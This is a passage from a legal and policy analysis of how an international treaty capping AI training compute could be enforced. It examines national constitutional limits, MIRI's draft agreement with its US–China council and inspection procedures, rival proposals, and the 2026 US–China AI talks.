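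| An American official may adopt changes within a set range | It binds companies if the official agrees | The United States falls out of step with the treaty |

The third option has a good precedent in drug law. When a UN commission puts a new drug under international control, the Attorney General must, under the Controlled Substances Act, impose the domestic controls that the treaty requires. Prosecutors then charge dealers under the American order rather than the UN decision that prompted it. The Supreme Court has long let Congress give American officials such power if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide them. It has not struck down a federal law for lack of one since 1935.

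Even so, if the official took 90 days to issue the order, 1,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed could meanwhile perform about 3 × 10^24 operations, three times the new limit. The statute could let the official act at once and take public comments afterward. It should also specify whether a run already under way may finish, because the Constitution forbids punishing people for acts that were legal when they did them.

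### State thresholds and federal law

Some American states have their own compute thresholds. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and normally gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold but allows only 72 hours. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, reports that Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models.

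Under the Constitution, federal statutes and self-executing treaties override conflicting state laws, an effect called preemption. A treaty threshold of 10^25 would not necessarily conflict with California's 10^26, because a developer could seek federal approval at the lower figure and still publish the documents California requires at the higher one. A conflict could arise if the treaty made certain incident reports confidential and California required the developer to publish them. Congress could resolve the conflict by writing the confidentiality rule into the implementing act. Under *Medellín*, the President could not resolve it alone by relying on a treaty that is not self-executing.

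State laws may also intrude on federal foreign policy. In *Crosby* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalized companies for doing business in Burma, because it interfered with federal sanctions. A state law barring Chinese tenants from data centers would be open to the same challenge if the federal government had agreed to license those tenants. Even so, Congress can't order state officials to carry out a federal program, so it would have to rely on federal inspectors or pay the states to help.

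Federal bills have become less restrictive of state rules during 2026. A June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have suspended state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The draft covered state laws on AI development (GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026)). In July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which aimed to set uniform national standards and avoid differing state regulations (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)).

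Trahan has since revised that bill, and two other proposals have appeared: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft whose sponsors published an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). None of the three would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), so California could lower its threshold to 10^24 even if a federal regulator chose 10^25.

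The SAFE draft comes closest to a federal compute limit. It would let the Commerce Department's AI center require companies to accept bounds on "inputs to the development of frontier models", and computing power is one of the main inputs. If Congress passed the draft, the center might be able to apply a treaty threshold without another statute. But the draft's evaluators inside AI companies would be American officials, so international inspectors would still need their own legal right of access.

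### China's data and secrecy laws

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law bans giving data to foreign police or courts without approval. It also requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests according to Chinese law and China's treaties, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. In serious cases, the authorities can fine a company that breaks the ban up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and revoke its business license.

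It is unclear whether an international compute inspectorate would count as a foreign law enforcement body. A cautious Chinese data center operator would assume that it did and refuse to hand over logs until an official approved. Because the law refers to treaties, China could avoid this problem by agreeing in the treaty which records inspectors may have and which ministry releases them.

State-secrets law is a more serious obstacle because its penalties are heavier and its scope is hard to predict. Secrets can include scientific and economic information, and illegally giving them to foreigners can bring a life sentence. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison over the purchase of a commercial database on Chinese oil wells. Officials classified the data only after the sale. An engineer who told an inspector how many Huawei chips a data center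 had installed might reasonably fear a similar prosecution.

China has nevertheless admitted international inspectors for decades. It issued national rules on controlled chemicals in 1995, before it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the OPCW has since carried out hundreds of inspections there. Inspectors also monitor Japan's destruction of chemical weapons that the Japanese army abandoned in China during the Second World War. China chooses which civilian nuclear sites the IAEA may inspect, so it can leave its military plants off the list.

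In both fields, the government decided in advance what inspectors could see, which removed the risk for the people who showed it to them. A compute treaty could work the same way at declared data centers, but surprise visits to undeclared ones would be harder. Under China's 2023 Foreign Relations Law, applying a treaty must not harm national sovereignty, security or the public interest, which gives the Chinese government grounds for refusal as broad as the American President's. A Chinese company has little chance of resisting an inspection that the leadership has approved, or of allowing one that the leadership has not approved, while an American company can at least make the government go to a judge.

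### Constitutional review in Germany and France

Some constitutional courts check whether a government may transfer power to an international body. Germany's Basic Law allows the federal government to give sovereign powers to international organizations, but only through a law. A compute body would exercise such powers if it could order a data center in Frankfurt to stop a training run, but probably not if it could only report the run to the German government.

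Germany's Federal Constitutional Court can stop a transfer of powers even after parliament has approved it. In February 2020 it struck down the law approving a new European patent court, whose judgments would apply directly to German companies. The Bundestag, the lower house, had approved the law unanimously, but with only about 35 members present. The constitution required the votes of two-thirds of all members because the patent court was closely tied to the European Union. The Bundestag passed the law again with that majority, and the patent court opened in June 2023. A global compute body would probably need only an ordinary majority, because the two-thirds rule applies to transfers connected with the EU.

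The same court has been fairly tolerant of treaties that develop over time. In 2001 it rejected a claim that the Bundestag should have voted on NATO's new strategy, which expanded the alliance's role in crises outside its members' territory. The judges found that the strategy stayed within the aims parliament had approved. On that reasoning, a German government could accept a cut in the compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP without another vote if the original treaty provided for such changes. Extending the treaty from training to the everyday use of AI models would more likely require new approval.

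In 1999, France's Constitutional Council reviewed the treaty creating the International Criminal Court. The treaty lets the court's prosecutor take some investigative steps on a member's territory without that state's authorities present, such as interviewing a willing witness. The council held that this could infringe the essential conditions of national sovereignty, so France had to amend its constitution before ratifying the treaty. A treaty that let compute inspectors question engineers in France without a French official present could face the same objection.

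## Who would enforce a compute treaty under current proposals

Constitutional limits like these would apply to any compute treaty, but so far researchers, not governments, have written the drafts. The most detailed is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Under MIRI's draft, each state would police its own companies, but the United States and China would control almost every international decision.

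### The limits in MIRI's draft

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote fifteen articles and a commentary on each. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit computation instead.

Under the draft, developers could freely train models with up to 10^22 FLOP. They would need advance approval between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Above 10^24, the draft bans training, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. It also bans further training above 10^23 FLOP for models that already existed when the agreement took effect. The main ban's 10^24 limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would have been illegal.

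The draft also covers any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work on the same job or have fast enough links. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because that many H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. They also cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI ability falls by two-thirds each year, so the limits might have to fall too.

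### States' duties and the two-member council

Each member state would have to ban forbidden training by anyone within its jurisdiction. Within 120 days it would have to find every covered cluster, move the chips into declared facilities and file a register of their locations and serial numbers. According to the commentary, however, finding all the clusters of between 16 and 100 chips would probably take two years. Governments would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Private owners could keep their chips, but would have to accept continuous monitoring.

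A new Coalition Technical Body would keep the registers, coordinate the monitoring and maintain a list of permitted training methods. It could order a developer to pause a training run, but it would have no police force. In an emergency, its director-general could change the thresholds immediately, and the changes could last up to 30 days.

An Executive Council would oversee the Technical Body. Its only initial members would be the United States and China, which would have to agree on every decision. Either country could also veto the Technical Body's decisions. The council could invite other governments to its debates, but they could not vote.

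The council could even amend the agreement, with changes taking effect once all its members agreed. Other parties could only make recommendations. Malaysia could therefore be bound by new duties its government had opposed. International law lets a state accept such a rule in advance, though some national constitutions would make that difficult.

The United States and China would have a direct role inside other countries through their power to approve training runs. Before a run above 10^22 FLOP, the government responsible would send the Technical Body a report with all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the data center would then both have to approve the run in writing. The draft doesn't limit their grounds for refusal. A government that objected could start a dispute, but the United States and China would also decide the dispute.

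### The Malaysian cluster under the draft

If Malaysia joined, it would have to declare the Singaporean company's cluster of 1,000 H100s. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would have to move into larger facilities, but this one is just large enough that the company could probably keep its chips where they are.

Scher and colleagues calculate that 1,000 H100s could pass 10^24 FLOP in 11.7 days, assuming the chips use 8-bit numbers and run at half their peak speed. At 40 percent of peak 16-bit speed, the same run would take about 29 days. At the faster rate, the cluster would pass 10^22 FLOP in under three hours, so almost any serious training job would need American and Chinese approval.

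Suppose a Chinese developer wanted to train a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP at a data center in Malaysia. Malaysia would report the run, and an American and a Chinese inspector would travel to the data center. If the American refused to approve the run and the developer started anyway, the inspectors could not arrest anyone or seize the machines. Malaysian officials would have to shut down the run under Malaysian law. The draft treaty also allows for off-switches that the Executive Council could use remotely, but AI chips don't have these yet.

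The Technical Body would normally approve sales of AI chips between members, but the draft agreement does not require the United States to drop its own export controls. A chip owner could have an American inspector's written approval for a training run and still need a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security to rent out the chips.

### From a tip to an inspection

The draft's procedure for suspected violations is faster than the one for chemical weapons. If an electrician told the Japanese embassy in Kuala Lumpur that the same owner had another 1,000 H100s in an undeclared warehouse, and that a banned training run had just started there, members would have to protect the electrician from retaliation and offer asylum.

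| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint to Malaysia, the director-general and the council | Japan | None |
| Acknowledgment | Malaysia | 36 hours |
| Explanation | Malaysia | 5 days |
| Vote on a challenge inspection | United States and China, which must both agree | None |
| Access to the warehouse | Malaysia | 24 hours after the council calls for it |
| Inspection | A team that both Malaysia and Japan accept | None |
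| Decision on a violation | United States and China, which must both agree | None |

While Malaysia arranged access, other members' officials could watch the warehouse and search people and vehicles leaving it. Malaysia would need a law allowing foreign officials to do this. It could delay the inspection by rejecting the proposed inspectors, although the Technical Body would keep lists of inspectors governments had already accepted. No member would have to allow more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

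If the inspectors found a banned run, the council could require more monitoring, call for sanctions or make Malaysia give up chips. It could also recommend that members take "Protective Actions", which range from sabotage to military strikes. National courts would still decide any punishment of the owner or developer.

If Japan waited five days for an explanation and the council voted at once, inspectors could enter on the sixth day, when the run would be about half finished. If the council debated for another week, the developer could finish first. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need only about 28 hours, less time than Malaysia would be given to acknowledge the complaint. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to detect clusters that large by their power use and construction. Japan could also request an inspection without waiting for Malaysia's explanation.

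### If the suspect is the United States or China

The same procedure fails when a council member is the suspect. If American intelligence found a hidden data center in western China, the United States could propose a challenge inspection, but China could block both the inspection and a finding that it had violated the agreement. The United States could do the same if it were the suspect. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by excluding both the accuser and the accused from the vote.

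Excluding only the accused would not work on a two-member council, because the accuser would then decide alone. Adding members under the present rules would make matters worse, since each would also have a veto. The council would need several more members and some form of majority voting, which the United States and China would both have reason to resist.

Scher and colleagues rely on other safeguards. Monitors would already be inside every declared data center, so watching the largest known clusters would not require a vote. The two governments would also verify compliance themselves, using satellites, intercepted communications and informants. Each would promise not to interfere with the other's satellites and sensors or hide forbidden activity from them. The Technical Body would have to share everything it learned with both governments.

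These measures would probably reveal a very large secret project but would be less reliable at finding a few thousand chips inside a military base. A government that blocked an inspection would look suspicious, but the other government would then have to choose between sanctions, withdrawal and force. Members could take Protective Actions without the council's permission. Under the proposal as written, the United States would therefore need China's vote to inspect a Chinese warehouse but could attack it without a vote. The council would review the attack afterward, and the United States could block any finding against itself.

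### Work split between several countries

Article VIII of the draft restricts research that could make superintelligence easier to build, such as research on more efficient training methods. Its fourth paragraph bars members from helping with prohibited research anywhere, whether by funding, hosting or supervising it or by providing chips. The commentary gives an example of work that crosses borders, in which a company in one country has an employee in a second country who operates chips in a third.

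Suppose a Singaporean company pays an engineer in Shanghai to test a prohibited method on chips in Malaysia. Singapore would have to stop the funding, China the engineer's work, and Malaysia the hosting. Each country would have to act even if most of the project was elsewhere.

The paragraph covers only prohibited research. For training runs, the draft makes each state responsible for "any entity within its jurisdiction", without defining jurisdiction or ranking competing claims. If the Chinese developer trained an ordinary model in Malaysia, then Malaysia, China and perhaps Singapore could all have to report it. Duplicate reports would do no harm, but each government might leave the reporting to another. The draft could prevent this by requiring the host state to report every run on its territory and by extending the fourth paragraph's ban on assistance to cover illegal training.

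### Taiwan and countries outside the agreement

Only treaty members could make AI chips, or own or operate them in monitored quantities. Taiwan is a difficult case because TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and China opposes any treaty that treats Taiwan as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest following the nuclear precedent, in which the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under an arrangement that includes the United States. Taiwan could similarly declare that it considers itself bound by the compute agreement and admit inspectors.

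Taiwan would take a greater risk than it does with the IAEA, because the Technical Body would have to pass everything it learned to Beijing. Counting finished chips at the factory gate could reduce that risk. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors similarly checked vehicles leaving certain missile plants without entering the plants.

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the agreement. Those countries could still rent computing power in member states under the Technical Body's supervision, though members could decide to stop this too. Like other border measures, these refusals to sell would raise few jurisdictional problems.

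The draft would also restrict trade between members. A sale of chipmaking machines from one member to another would need approval from both the United States and China. The Netherlands has objected strongly to one foreign government controlling ASML's exports, and the draft would give two foreign governments a veto over ASML's sales to other members.

A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to remove or disable its covered clusters and chipmaking equipment. It could still face Protective Actions after leaving. These conditions would make it harder for a country to build up an AI industry as a member and then withdraw. They might also discourage cautious governments from joining.

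### Force against a non-party

Article XII of the draft lets any member take Protective Actions if credible evidence shows that a state or private group is violating or about to violate the agreement's limits in order to develop superintelligence. Members could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data center. They would normally have to try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council first, and any action would have to be necessary and proportionate. The attacking state would have to explain its reasons publicly and stop once the threat was over. It could not annex territory or use the attack to change a government.

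Scher and colleagues base this power on Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack, but many governments accept that a state may also act against an attack that is about to happen. They often cite the test that the American secretary of state Daniel Webster set out after British forces destroyed the steamer *Caroline* in 1837. Under that test, the need for self-defense had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means".

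Attacking to prevent a more distant danger has much less support. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor. In 2005 the International Court of Justice held that Article 51 does not let states use force merely to protect perceived security interests. Several Western governments, however, defended or declined to criticize the 2025 strikes on Iran.

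Supporters of the draft could argue that "imminent" should mean the last chance to prevent a catastrophe. The United States and Britain have used a similar argument about terrorism, and a training run that takes 12 days leaves little time for diplomacy. But a company training a commercial model, unlike a terrorist planning an attack, may intend no harm. To avoid the question of intent, the draft presumes that unauthorized development above its limits aims at superintelligence. That presumption can bind only countries that have joined.

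Members would be in a different position because they would have agreed to Article XII and promised not to treat measured Protective Actions as aggression. The African Union's founding treaty similarly lets it intervene in a member state in cases such as genocide. But lawyers disagree about whether a treaty can justify force against a government that objects at the time, and the UN Charter prevails over conflicting treaties. The 1960 Treaty of Guarantee let Britain, Greece and Turkey "take action" to restore Cyprus's constitutional order. Turkey cited the treaty when it invaded Cyprus in 1974, and it still has troops there.

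An attack on a state that has not joined the treaty would very probably be illegal without the Security Council's authorization. The council could authorize force under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, but Russia, Britain or France could veto it even if the United States and China agreed.

Scher and colleagues argue that states would consider force whether or not the agreement mentioned it, and that clear rules would strengthen deterrence and limit abuse. They cite the strikes on Iran and the Stuxnet computer attack on its centrifuges as precedents, though these show only that governments carry out such attacks, not that the law permits them. MIRI's *Summary* adds that the agreement aims to prevent war by giving governments alternatives, such as inspections and a dispute procedure. This is plausible between members, but a state outside the agreement could not use the dispute procedure.

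*Article XII*, a version of the clause on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would require the Executive Council to report on each action to a conference of all the parties. That would expose the United States and China to more criticism, but the conference would apparently have no power to stop them.

### Control by two powers and the loss of secrets

Many governments would object to giving two rivals control over everyone else's AI. Scher and colleagues reply that the United States and China lead the field, so no agreement could work without them, and that a small council can act quickly. Other states would gain access to chips and protection from a danger they could not stop alone, and some might eventually join the council.

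These reasons justify a large role for both powers better than they justify giving them all the votes. The commentary compares the Executive Council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which has 35 members and no vetoes. Speed matters in an emergency, but the director-general could already change thresholds alone for 30 days. The council could let other members vote on amendments without slowing any inspection.

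The two powers would also influence small projects. A Brazilian university that wanted to use 2 × 10^22 FLOP would need written permission from both an American and a Chinese official. A tariff dispute could delay the project even if nobody thought the model was dangerous.

Companies would worry more about their secrets because inspectors would see all the code and training data for a monitored run, including those of companies that compete with American and Chinese firms. The draft requires access logs and protection against copying, and it bars inspectors from removing data or storage devices. Inspectors could still remember useful ideas, though sensitive sites could limit foreign inspectors' access and rely more on automated checks.

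The ban on unapproved training methods would reduce this risk, since the code for a legal run should contain few new techniques. Valuable data and business information would remain exposed, however. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak secrets, but they think preventing human extinction justifies it. A government that thought extinction unlikely would probably disagree.

Some checks require less access. Scher and Thiergart describe limiting the speed of the connections between groups of chips, so that a data center can run finished models but can't efficiently train large ones. Inspectors would need to examine the cables and equipment but not the code. This would suit a data center that only runs models for customers, though not one that trains models legally.

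### Who enforces in the other proposals

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would also ban models above 10^24 FLOP, and would require states to regulate those above 10^21. Each state would enforce the rules on its own territory, report large concentrations of chips and tell the UN Security Council about suspected violators. The parties would negotiate later over an international agency and a procedure for outside investigators. Malaysia would keep more control than under MIRI's draft, but other states would have to trust its reports until an agency existed. The United States and China could each veto Security Council action against itself.

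Under Miotti's text, only 32-bit operations count, although developers usually train large models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. A developer could therefore argue that most of its computation doesn't count. MIRI's draft addresses this by using the number of operations in the developer's own format if that gives a higher total.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) starts from existing national rules and uses 10^26 FLOP as the usual threshold. National regulators would first require companies to announce large training runs. Later they could require risk assessments, approve runs in advance and audit data centers. An International AI Agency would monitor these national systems. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, states without a system certified by the agency could not import advanced chips.

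At the faster speed Scher and colleagues assume, the 1,000 chips in Malaysia would need more than three years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so Belfield's main rules would rarely affect the developer. Malaysia would still need a certified regulator before it could import more advanced chips. This requirement resembles Trager and colleagues' plan to certify states, which also relies on enforcement at the border.

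Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each item that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. That makes a chip embargo easier to organize than a nuclear one, though it would work less well against China, which makes some of its own AI chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers" that governments could use to check compliance with a treaty, though it does not propose one. Three are technical: security features built into chips, separate devices that record the data passing between chips, and separate devices that record physical signs such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Ideally, each layer could detect violations even if the others failed. Governments could use only the last three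 soon, because the technical layers still need research.

The framework covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so the Malaysian cluster would be too small. Baker and colleagues leave the choice of enforcer to governments. They warn that some monitoring tools could also disable chips, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. MIRI's draft meets this condition for remote off-switches, which the Executive Council would control jointly, but not for Protective Actions, which any member could take alone.

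| Proposal | Who acts against companies | Who checks governments | Response to a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | National authorities | Other states, and later perhaps an agency | Report to the Security Council |
| Belfield | National regulators | International AI Agency | Loss of chip imports |
| Scher and colleagues | National authorities, with American and Chinese approval of larger runs | Technical Body, the United States and China | Council measures or Protective Actions |
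| Baker and colleagues | Left open | Governments, using the six layers | Left open |

Belfield's plan would be the easiest to reconcile with existing law because it extends national regulation and export controls. MIRI's draft would detect violations much sooner, but only by giving foreign officials powers that few governments have accepted in peacetime. None of the proposals has a convincing way to compel the United States or China to comply.

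### The US–China talks

The U.S. and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI risks. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month, they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), are almost identical, except that the White House calls AI "Super Intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred name for it.

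Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel should let each government quickly alert the other if something goes seriously wrong with one of its own models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the American remote-access rule took effect. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,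 Bessent says*). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work.

MIRI imagines that the two countries might reach a treaty gradually. They would first make joint promises about dangerous uses of AI and begin tracking the chips in their own countries. Next they would set up secure communication channels, tell each other about their most important AI systems and give notice of large training runs. They would then negotiate limits and test ways to verify them. The incident channel and the reported understanding on military AI resemble some of the early steps. But neither government has publicly promised to tell the other where its chips are or when it plans a large training run. As of early December 2026, they have published no joint text on limiting compute.
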